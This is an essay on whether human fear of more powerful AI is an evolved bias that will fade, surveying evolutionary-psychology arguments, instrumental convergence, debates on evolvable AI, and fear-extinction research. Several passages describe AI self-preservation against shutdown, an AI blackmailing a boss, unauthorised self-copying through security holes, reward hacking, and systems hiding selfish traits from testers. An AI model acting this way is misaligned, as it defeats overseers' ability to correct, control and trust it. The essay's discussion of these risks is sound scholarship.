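# Is human fear of more powerful beings an evolved bias that fades as technology changes?

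## The claim and its four parts

Some critics attribute worry about artificial intelligence to human evolution. They argue that ancestral humans who were wary of anyone able to overpower them left more descendants, so people today inherit that wariness and direct it at machines that do not warrant it. Some add that the fear will fade as technology changes, as they think fear of nuclear weapons did. The argument is mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. It also touches on the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast.

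In September 2026, the news reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and written on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Suppose a woman who had never thought about superintelligence follows the story, looks up the arguments and sleeps badly for a week. A friend tells her to relax. She inherited her fear, the friend says, from ancestors who had good reason to dread stronger rivals, and a news story about software has now triggered it.

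Edward Clint, an evolutionary psychologist, gives much the same answer in Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*. He compares fear of AI to the sweating palms of visitors on the glass catwalk over the Grand Canyon, who are in no danger.

In its fullest version, the friend's answer contains four separate claims:

1. Existence: people fear more powerful agents. (A more powerful agent is a being or group that acts on goals and could impose its will on the person judging it, whether by strength, numbers, weapons or intelligence.)
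2. Origin: natural selection produced that fear.
3. Error: the fear misleads people about the powerful agents they face now or will face soon.
4. Fading: the fear will weaken as technology changes.

An evolved bias is a tendency that natural selection shaped and that leads to systematic error in present conditions. Anyone who calls the fear of more powerful beings an evolved bias therefore has to show both that natural selection shaped it and that it leads to such error, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

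### How the parts come apart

People might have learned to fear powerful agents from parents, history lessons and films rather than inheriting the fear. The existence part of the claim would then be true, but the origin part would be false. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) cites the sociologist Andrew Tudor's view that when a culture keeps warning its members that some activity is dangerous, it provides "the soil in which fearfulness may grow". Many cultures have warned their members about tyrants, invading armies and, for the last century or so, robots.

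The claim about origin can also be true while the claim about error is false. Tudor, and later Kieslich and colleagues, use the example of a tiger, which people react to very differently in the wild than in a zoo. If natural selection produced the fear of large predators, that fear serves a person in the wild well but would mislead a zoo visitor into fleeing. The fear has the same origin in both places, but the zoo tiger is caged. Studying human ancestors can't tell us whether an advanced AI is more like the wild tiger or the caged one, because that depends on the AI and the controls on it. Some people who trace the fear to human nature acknowledge this limit. In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Berent (2020) traces the story of an AI takeover to a built-in principle of human thought. She considers a takeover improbable but grants that her explanation does not prove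 it impossible.

Even if the fear is now an error, it may not fade as technology changes, because evolution is slow. Critics who say that the fear was once useful and no longer is are appealing to evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that suited ancestral conditions works badly in modern ones. The standard example is the taste for sweetness, which *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes as a rule to eat sweet food as soon as it is available. The rule worked well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. It works badly now that sugary food is easy to get, but people still like sugar. Such traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve, so the environment can change much faster than they do.

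The claim that the fear evolved is in some tension with the claim that it fades as technology changes. If selection built the fear over thousands of generations, selection will not remove it in fifty years, so any fading must have a faster cause. One possible cause is habituation, the weakening of a response when its trigger keeps recurring without consequence. But habituation takes time and repeated uneventful encounters, and a Singularity might not allow either. People can also get used to a danger that hasn't diminished, as those who live on the slopes of a volcano do. So a decline in fear of AI would not by itself show that the fear had been mistaken.

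Mismatch is also different from error. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, says it occurs when gene variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it by function, as occurring when the environment has changed so that a trait no longer produces the effects for which selection kept it, or produces them less well. Neither definition mentions false belief. A sweet tooth can ruin someone's health without giving them any false beliefs, since sugar really is full of calories. To argue from mismatch to error, the critic has to show that the fear makes people overestimate danger.

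On the functional definition, the mismatch could even be that people fear too little. If fear exists to get people away from things that could harm them, it also fails when a dangerous machine doesn't trigger it because the machine has no teeth and makes no noise.

The claim that the fear is mistaken doesn't depend on the claim that it evolved, either. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter disputes a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, OpenAI's model GPT-4 decided to hire a human through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle, and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and cites transcripts from the organisation that ran the test. If she is right, the studio audience that gasped was misled, and the inaccurate retelling is enough to explain why. An essay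 for Just Tech, a platform of the Social Science Research Council, instead cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. That argument relies on the track record of such predictions, so it would be just as strong or weak if humans had no evolved fears.

Finally, all four parts could be true and AI could still be dangerous for an unrelated reason. A neurologist who replied to Clint in Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017) agrees that an inherited distrust of the unknown lies behind the fear of hostile robots. The neurologist still fears AI, arguing that people who hand their memory and concentration over to machines will lose both.

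### Fear, judged risk and concern

Much of the evidence on how people feel about AI comes from surveys and anecdotes, which do not all measure the same thing. Fear is an emotion, while judged risk is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is. Pollsters often ask about "concern", which is vaguer than either.

Some evidence of fear itself comes from clinicians. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, writes that therapists are seeing more people with anxiety about AI, and that one of them, Candice Thompson in Silicon Valley, now discusses it as a regular part of her workday. These clients presumably feel actual fear. But they all went to a therapist, and some are in the industry's home region, so the reports don't show how common the fear is among other people.

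Judged risk is easier to poll. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The question was about likelihood, despite the word "fear" in that title. Someone can calmly answer "somewhat likely", and many respondents probably did, since 85% of those in the survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

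Concern is further still from fear of a powerful agent. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% chose "more concerned than excited". A respondent could give that answer while thinking about jobs, schoolwork or faked videos. Because the question compares concern with excitement, the share can also rise when people become less excited but no more worried.

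People can fear something they judge to be safe, or judge something to be dangerous without fearing it. On Clint's catwalk, a visitor can be certain that the glass will hold and still sweat. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, describes the reverse. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would give the world cheap energy but carry a 10% chance of killing all human life in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it. Yet some AI researchers say comparable things about their own field, and the public reaction has been nothing like what he would expect.

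The distinction matters because existence, origin and fading are about the emotion, while error is mostly about judged risk. A racing heart is neither true nor false, and it misleads people only through what it leads them to believe or do. So the friend in the opening case needs a causal link from the woman's fear to her estimate of the danger. Wiggins relies on a link that psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky something is partly by how it makes them feel.

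Kieslich and colleagues argue for a link in the opposite direction. They start from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how people evaluate their situation. Someone becomes afraid when they see a threat, see that it bears on their own goals, and doubt that they can cope with it. On this account, an applicant whose loan depends on an AI system becomes afraid if she thinks a refusal is likely enough and would hurt her enough, not because she fears the computer itself. Perceiving a threat is therefore necessary for fear but not sufficient, because a person who expects to cope may stay calm.

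They tested the idea on 891 members of a German online panel in the autumn of 2019. Each participant considered AI in one area (lending, hiring or medicine) and rated from 1 to 5 how threatening it would be for AI to recognise things, make predictions, give recommendations or take decisions there. Participants then rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. They rated AI that takes decisions as the most threatening in all three areas, with averages between 3.6 and 4.4, while AI that only detects diseases averaged under 2. This loosely fits the idea that people react more to power over them than to cleverness, and the researchers suggest loss of autonomy as a possible reason.

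Perceived threat did predict fear. A rating one point higher for any single function went with about 0.19 points more fear, which the researchers call a small effect. (The model adds the four functions together, so a person who rated all of them one point higher would report roughly 0.7 points more fear, which is not so small.)

This gives the frightened woman some support against her friend. If judgment comes before fear, she became afraid because she believed a number she heard from an Anthropic researcher, and her friend should be disputing that number. But the participants rated threat and fear in the same questionnaire, so the order of cause and effect comes from the theory, not the data. The participants were also unusually well educated, and nobody asked them about superintelligence.

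The catwalk is also a problem for the theory, because people there seem to feel fear without perceiving a threat. A defender could reply that some appraisals are fast and unconscious, and that part of the visitor's mind does register a drop. That may well be right, but a questionnaire that collects considered ratings would miss those appraisals, which are the ones the evolutionary critic has in mind. Both links most likely exist, but it is unclear how much of people's judgment about AI each one explains.

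### Where the rival views part from the claim

Three views conflict with the friend's answer, each at a different point. On the first, the fear is evolved and sound. Existence and origin hold, but error does not, because agents that can overpower people are often dangerous and an AI could become one. On the second, selection shaped human fears but left people too calm about AI, which hardly triggers them, so the error is too little fear. On the third, the origin of a fear doesn't show whether the fear is mistaken, so error doesn't follow even if existence and origin hold. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) makes this last point with a parody argument that very large machines cannot exist because ancestral humans had reason to fear large members of their tribe.

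| View | Existence | Origin | Error | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, too much fear | Yes |
| Evolved and sound | Yes | Yes | No | Not committed |
| Evolution left people too calm | For familiar agents, hardly for AI | Yes | Yes, too little fear | Not committed |
| Origin settles nothing | Can grant it | Can grant it | Does not follow from origin | Not committed |

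Few writers accept every claim in the top row. Clint argues for existence, origin and error, but his example of a glass catwalk, if anything, counts against fading, because people's palms sweat even when they know the glass is safe.

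## The view that the fear is a leftover from ancestral life

Critics who trace fear of AI to human evolution often run together two different arguments. The first, about the person who is afraid, is that natural selection made people fear strong outsiders, and AI triggers this fear although it poses no such threat. The second, about the AI, is that people expect it to want power because the cleverest creatures they know are other people, whom natural selection made competitive. Either argument could be right without the other, because someone who is too easily frightened could still be facing a machine that would take over, and someone calm could be wrong about what a machine would do.

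### An alarm for strong outsiders

Edward Clint made the argument about the fearful person in a December 2017 Quillette essay. He starts with life before courts, laws and states, when violence was a common way to settle disputes and a profitable way to get resources. People from other groups were therefore always a potential threat, even before anyone had met them. An abandoned campsite or an unfamiliar tool meant that outsiders were active nearby, and natural selection would have favoured people who became wary at such small clues.

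Wariness that protects against attack should grow with the damage outsiders could do, so Clint expects it to rise with their capability and formidability (how able they seem to inflict harm in a conflict). Twenty sets of tracks should frighten people more than one set, and a well-made weapon more than a fishing pole. An AI that could outthink everyone would be the most formidable outsider of all, though Clint says only that this is "perhaps" why strong AI worries people.

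All of this concerns people's reactions to other people. Clint uses aliens and ghosts to show that the alarm also responds to minds that aren't human. Writers keep imagining aliens who cross vast distances to abduct people, enslave them or take their resources, which is what people fear from other groups of people. Those who believe that aliens have abducted them mostly tell frightening stories, whereas delusions about psychics and faith healers tend to be happy, which Clint thinks is because psychics and healers belong to the believer's own group. In almost every ghost story, death turns an ordinary person into a fixated psychopath, even though the ghost keeps its memories and language, has no needs and can't be hurt. Clint thinks these assumptions make sense only if people have an inborn distrust of outsiders who might be hostile.

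The examples are weak evidence for a bias. Storytellers choose villains that will frighten an audience, and stories about harmless ghosts are rarely retold. Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers who share much of Clint's optimism about AI, disagree with him about aliens. They note in *The Selfish Machine?* that alien life would almost certainly trace back to natural selection, so it could well be as selfish and power-hungry as humans. If they are right, fear of aliens is a sensible inference. Ghost stories also suggest that power isn't the main trigger of fear. A dead child in a nightgown isn't powerful, but she frightens readers because they don't know what she wants.

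To establish that the fear is mistaken as well as evolved, Clint has to show that people overrate the danger of AI, and his main evidence is dogs. Breeders made them smarter in some respects and tamer at the same time, so greater intelligence doesn't have to bring greater aggression. Aggression, he argues, is a complex adaptation that selection needs thousands or millions of years to build, and it doesn't appear by accident. He concludes that AI developers won't produce it by mistake, and that even a very powerful AI could have "the temperament of a panda bear". For readers who doubt that an AI's mind would differ so much from a human one, he adds that some human groups are hundreds of times more violent than others. He attributes this to their environment, so even a humanlike AI could turn out peaceful in the right surroundings.

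But breeders select dogs for the traits they want, and some want fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich, who also compare AI to dogs, mention the American Bully XL, a breed that can endanger even its owners, and say a military could select AI systems for lethality in the same way. Christopher Reuenthal raised a similar worry in Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018). He expected the first AI with general intelligence to come from a military programme, because states have more reason than companies to pay for such a risky project, and he thought its makers would intend it for domination.

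Reuenthal also argues that worry about AI need not rest on fear of the unknown. His main example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which humans build a perfectly ethical superintelligence. It studies human life and concludes that suffering outweighs happiness in almost everyone, and that people can't see this because evolution gave them a bias towards existing. It then decides, out of kindness, that nobody should exist. Reuenthal admits that the premise about suffering is hard to prove, but the example describes a machine that is lethal without being aggressive.

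Clint wrote that he knew of nobody qualified to predict the future, and described his outlook as "cautiously optimistic". This was partly because he saw two kinds of AI, one that loosely resembled the nervous system and could do almost nothing, and another that was nothing like it and could beat people at chess. Today's language models are neural networks, which belong to the first kind. His reassurance about the state of the technology therefore no longer holds, but his account of human psychology doesn't depend on it.

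### AI as a member of another group

Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, develop an academic version of the idea that people treat AI as an outsider. They hold that much of human behaviour comes from a handful of evolved motives, each activated by particular cues. For self-protection, the cues include angry faces, unfamiliar men and members of other groups. Once this motive is active, people see threats that aren't there. In an experiment they cite, participants in this state saw anger in neutral faces, especially those of men and of people from other ethnic groups.

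AI is new in evolutionary terms, but it increasingly talks like a person. Lim and colleagues suggest that people may therefore take it for a person from another group, and they predict that people will distrust it, particularly when its "intentions" are unclear. They cite experiments in which participants were more hostile to robots on the other team than to humans on the other team, for example by blasting them with noise. They also cite economic games in which participants gave less money to machines than to people.

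Neither result requires fear. A participant might reasonably think that a robot doesn't mind noise and has no use for money. Lim and colleagues also report that people compete less with robots on their own team than with humans on the opposing team. Moving a robot from one team to the other doesn't make it any weaker, so what changes people's behaviour in these games is whose side it is on. That fits an evolved suspicion of outsiders better than an evolved fear of anyone powerful. (Laboratory evidence about fear of power itself is a separate matter.)

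Another motive in the framework, social status, gives people a different reason to dislike AI. High standing brings resources and allies, so people watch for rivals who could take it from them. Lim and colleagues argue that AI triggers this motive when people think it could replace them at work, and they list customer service agents, financial traders and travel advisers among the jobs it is already taking. A travel adviser can feel this threat without imagining that AI would hurt anybody, and she may well be right about her job. Lim and colleagues are concerned about mismatch, in which new conditions can trigger old motives in ways that cause stress and other harm. Their argument leaves open how dangerous AI is.

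### Fear of what is different

The economist Robin Hanson thinks both difference and power trigger the fear. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* he describes a rule of thumb that makes people warier of things that differ more from what they know. The extreme case is something different, unknown and powerful, which can make the hair on people's necks stand up. He thinks the rule often served human ancestors well, because unfamiliar things are harder to predict and natural selection often favoured creatures who sided with others like themselves.

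Hanson thinks the rule misfires on AI because it leads people to treat their own descendants as strangers. Natural selection strongly favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. But few people in the past could do much for anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so humans never evolved a habit of favouring distant descendants that could hold the wariness in check. Hanson regards AIs as distant descendants because they inherit humour, stories, markets, law and much else from humanity, though no DNA. When people hear that AIs may become very different and very capable, perhaps soon, they react as they would to strangers. If they are frightened enough, he adds, even a tiny chance of disaster feels too high. He based this diagnosis partly on about a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk, which is thin support for a claim about human nature.

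By "misfiring" Hanson means that the fear leads people to do something that natural selection would not have favoured if such cases had been more common. That could be true even if the AIs were about to kill everyone now alive, provided that they counted as descendants and went on to flourish. Whether the fear misfires is therefore a separate question from whether AI will kill us. Hanson expects readers to object that they don't care what evolution favours. He answers that few moral thinkers would endorse raw fear of others merely because they might one day be different. But many people who worry about AI say that they fear what it might do, so this answer assumes the point in dispute. A commenter on the post also doubted that AIs count as family at all, and thought them much more likely to resemble predators, parasites or enemies.

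In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson. He agrees that people have long mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, but argues that some differences do warrant fear. His example is Bob, who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob gains a lot of power, parents are right to fear for their babies. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI generally don't care that it runs on silicon, and would gladly look after the welfare of an AI that could be happy.

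He then reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

The whole argument depends on step 2, which does not involve human evolution. To defend that step, Hanson has to say what AIs and future humans will be like.

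Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as humans do, because developers will build them to fill roles that humans fill now, and he expects laws and social incentives to restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough, because an AI could fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

Hanson has a better case about future humans. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks this happened mostly through competition, chance and economic change, and seldom through reasoning. He expects values to keep changing, and faster, even without AI, so people's distant descendants may hold values that people today would hate. Carlsmith is not sure the drift would be so extreme, but he takes the point seriously and draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that if the future would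 otherwise become horrifying, people who care about it have a reason to steer it more. He admits he is uncomfortable with the thought of controlling later generations' values, and he thinks people who want to control AIs' values should feel some of the same discomfort.

One of Carlsmith's readers thought he had missed another part of Hanson's view, that people wrongly picture AIs as a single bloc that would act together against humans. The reader wrote that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't think of themselves as a side. If people evolved to watch for hostile tribes, they might well see a tribe where there is none, so the evolutionary explanation could apply to a real mistake here. Another reader answered that having many separate AIs is reassuring only if many of them are reliably on humans' side, because otherwise humans could lose out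 to many AIs much as they would to one.

### Motives that evolution gave to humans

Berent argues that people confuse their own fear with menace in whatever frightens them, and so come to see a machine they fear as rebellious. Other critics think the mistake lies in people's idea of intelligence, and their explanation doesn't depend on anyone being frightened.

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes this line along with Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems without any wish to dominate. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal itself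 has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process, so humans reason but also want to beat rivals and accumulate resources. People who know only human intelligence assume that these desires are part of intelligence itself.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same separation in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). Intelligence helped ancestral primates gain social dominance, so their descendants understandably link the two. But intelligence is an adaptation like horns, which don't give an animal the urge to dominate. Zador and LeCun speculate that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might never have linked intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get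 to mate. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need of a survival instinct, and the two conclude that these systems will serve whatever goals people set for them.

This is a better argument that the fear is mistaken than anything about campsites and ghosts, because it gives a reason to think that AI would lack the motive people fear. If it is sound, the friend who tells the sleepless woman to relax doesn't need to appeal to her ancestors.

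An AI with no desire for power could still do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Pinker considers an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals undermines the part about the AI. If being smart is different from wanting something, as he says, an AI could understand perfectly what people meant and still pursue something else because it doesn't care what they meant.

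### Power as a means

The main reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Its proponents accept that intelligence doesn't supply goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the thesis as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", quoted in Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

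Suppose someone gives a very capable robot the sole goal of fetching coffee. It compares plans by how likely each one is to end with coffee on the table. Being switched off on the way would prevent that, so it ranks plans higher when nobody can switch it off. Money and access to other machines also raise its chances of success, as they would for almost any other errand. A person who reached for the off switch would be in the robot's way, even though it feels no pride or rivalry and has no interest in ruling anyone.

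So the thesis depends on what the robot knows, how it plans and what goals it has, not on alpha males or the history of primates. The robot has to know that people could switch it off, plan far enough ahead for this to matter, and have no stronger goal of letting them do it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro allowed for that last condition. In a 2008 passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicted that AIs would have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

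In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument "weak and speculative" compared with natural selection, which is known to produce selfish creatures. In a later post, *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that people use the word "goal" for two very different things. An animal's goals are drives that persist across situations and belong to a creature bent on preserving itself, while a program's goals are narrow targets that apply in one context, and the program has no self. He writes that a language model will never do anything unless someone prompts it.

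That is a fair description of a chatbot. But a company that wants an AI agent to run a long project has to give it a goal that persists across many situations. One of Boudry's readers replied that agents already pursue goals, and do so over increasingly long periods. Such an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to work out that the project will fail if it loses its server. The disagreement is about whether the goals of trained agents stay as narrow as Boudry thinks, and studying evolved creatures can't settle that.

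Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects an earlier premise of the argument by denying that intelligence and values can be separated in the way the argument requires. No agent can examine every course of action. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences. Any intelligent system therefore needs values to pick out the few options that deserve attention. A language model absorbs human values along with human knowledge, so when asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will produce a word such as "evil". On this view, a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips could not exist, because it would have no way to narrow down the possibilities.

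The chess calculation shows that an agent needs shortcuts, but not that they have to be moral ones. It takes very little reasoning to see that one can't finish a job after being switched off, and a model could easily pick up that idea from human writing. Heylighen describes an AI that tries to save its user from dismissal by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails (training that makes the model refuse unethical steps) to prevent this, and they may. But the AI in his example has no wish to dominate and still adopts a harmful means that nobody asked for, which is the kind of behaviour that worries people who believe in instrumental convergence.

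### Domesticated and feral AI

Zador and LeCun also assume that AI doesn't evolve. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes this, and Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper in response to him. They use the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, under which natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that competing AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects selection to make them selfish, as it did most animals.

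Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too, yet people made them docile by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated as long as humans decide which of its members breed, and it goes feral when it escapes their control. By this test today's AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich agree that it could be a grave danger if AIs began to copy themselves and compete for computing time and money without supervision.

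A fear that evolved to warn people of selfish, competing outsiders would also be appropriate toward feral AIs, because much the same process would have made those AIs dangerous. So even on these critics' view, the fear is an error only as long as people control how AI systems reproduce.

A 2026 exchange in the journal PNAS concerned how long that will last. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think AI could evolve far faster than organisms do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this is because AI could pass on traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry agreed in a letter that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat,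 but argued that they had overstated how close it is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes in other machines. They say none of this is yet evolution, but that it allows a transition from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one.

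Boudry responds that dog breeders, too, worked for thousands of years without knowing what was going on inside the animals. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a dog endangered a few people at most, and the dog couldn't copy itself. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because once a model is in use, its future propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone. This may be true of released models. Before release, though, developers try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness, as he and Friederich expect, so a system that hid those signs would be more likely to get through.

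Boudry and Friederich call this objection circular because a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them. The objection is circular if natural selection is the only possible source of such motives, but instrumental convergence is another possible source, and they explicitly leave that thesis aside.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because he thinks it has led to many deaths by holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that, whichever side is right, regulators can't act on the difference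 between a breeder setting and an ecosystem until someone has defined measurable thresholds for it.

### What training rewards

Heylighen makes a stronger claim than Boudry about present systems. He thinks nothing in the selection pressures or learning algorithms that shape AI would make it want power. Developers select it for usefulness, so he expects it to be submissive, to the point of flattering users who hold delusions.

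Heylighen himself describes a problem that complicates this picture. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour and training adjusts the model to score higher. If the scoring doesn't fully match what the designers wanted, the model may learn to exploit the gap, which researchers call reward hacking. Heylighen compares this to teachers who drill pupils for a particular exam instead of helping them understand the subject. Developers who select for usefulness can reward only what their scoring captures, so they may end up with a system that scores well but does something they never intended.

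Clint, Zador and LeCun all rely on the assumption that an AI will have whatever goals its makers choose to give it. Reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a badly designed score, makes that assumption look doubtful, although exploiting a score is very different from wanting to rule.

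## The view that the fear will fade

On this view, the fear of more powerful beings will fade because people get used to new technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects something similar in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that after "some initial shock" most people are already used to AI, and that people can adapt to almost anything. He thinks the Singularity will come gradually, with each wonder soon becoming routine, so that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable".

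Altman writes about amazement more than fear, and he doesn't say that either evolved. Grady and Castro (2023) discuss fear more explicitly in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They call the worry about generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and advise policymakers to pause new legislation until "the hysteria dissipates". If natural selection produced the fear, predictions like these require a mechanism that can weaken it within a few decades.

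### Genetic change is too slow

Biologists estimate how fast selection changes a trait with the breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, calls a cornerstone of quantitative genetics:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the parents' average for the trait and the average for their whole generation, including people who never have children. The heritability, $h^2$, is roughly the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. $R$ is the resulting difference between the children's average and the average for their parents' generation.

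If fear of powerful agents has a heritability of 0.3, and parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations less fearful than their generation, average fear would fall by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this fear. After three generations, or roughly 80 years, the fall would be about 0.09 standard deviations, and the average person would be about as fearful as someone at the 46th percentile today. A fall of one standard deviation would take about 33 generations, or 900 years.

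A heritability of 0.3 is a reasonable guess. Purves, Krebs and colleagues (2021) tested 1,937 young adult twins with a phone app that showed two circles and often played a scream with one of them (*Evidence for distinct genetic and environmental influences on fear acquisition and extinction*). Genetic differences explained about 15% of the variation in how well the twins first learned which circle came with the scream, 30% after more practice, and 15% in how they unlearned it. The twins rated how much they expected a scream, so the study measured something closer to judged risk than to terror.

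Natural selection still acts on people, but weakly. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants associated with a trait, in 409,629 British people. Several scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who volunteered may account for some of that change. Selection could also make people more fearful. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found selection against variants associated with a low risk of major depression, so there is no reason to assume that calm people will have more children.

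Behaviour can change much faster than genes, and even in the opposite direction. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* gives the example of women's age at first birth, which rose sharply in Europe and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century even though selection strongly favours having children early. Fear of powerful agents could fade just as quickly for cultural reasons, but babies would still be born with whatever disposition their ancestors had.

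### Getting used to AI

Harmless repetition can reduce fear through habituation, which is also why someone who moves next to a railway line stops waking up at night. It can also reduce fear through extinction, in which a person or animal has learned that a signal, such as a tone, comes before a harm, such as an electric shock, and then meets the signal repeatedly without the harm. Exposure therapy relies largely on extinction. Someone who is afraid of spiders approaches a real one in small steps and learns that nothing terrible happens.

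Extinction, the fading of a learned fear, can be quick. After the twins in the study by Purves and colleagues had learned to expect a scream, the app showed them each circle 18 more times in silence, and by the end almost none of them expected a scream.

But nobody can get used to a superintelligence before one exists. The sleepless woman can get used to news stories about AI, and after a year of using a chatbot without trouble, she may reasonably feel relaxed about chatbots. She would have learned much less about the kind of system in the news story, one that could overpower her.

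It's also unclear how used to AI people are. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi replies to Altman that people are used to it mostly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy benefits and take them for granted. If that's right, much of today's calm comes from inattention, and an event that holds people's attention for a week could end it.

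### Why lost fears come back

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews many experiments, mostly on rats, and concludes that extinction doesn't erase a fear. The animal learns that the signal is now safe but still remembers that it was dangerous. The signal becomes ambiguous, and the meaning that comes to mind depends on the setting, just as "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting gallery.

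The main evidence is an effect called renewal. A rat learns to fear a tone in one chamber and loses the fear in a second chamber. When the experimenter puts the rat back in the first chamber and plays the tone, the fear returns. More training doesn't prevent this. In one experiment, the rats stopped showing fear after about 20 harmless tones, and the experimenters continued to 84, but the fear still came back. It can also return in a third chamber where the rat has never heard the tone, though less strongly.

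Fears can return without a change of place. In spontaneous recovery, the animal loses its fear and shows it again some time later. Bouton suggests that the passage of time works like a change of setting. In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the rat a few shocks without the tone, and the tone then frightens it again.

Human fears behave similarly, although the effects so far look smaller. Bouton describes an experiment by Mystkowski and colleagues, who gave students with a fear of spiders one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later the students met the spider in both places. About 7.5% of the distress that the session had removed came back in the place where they had had the session, compared with about 30% in the other place.

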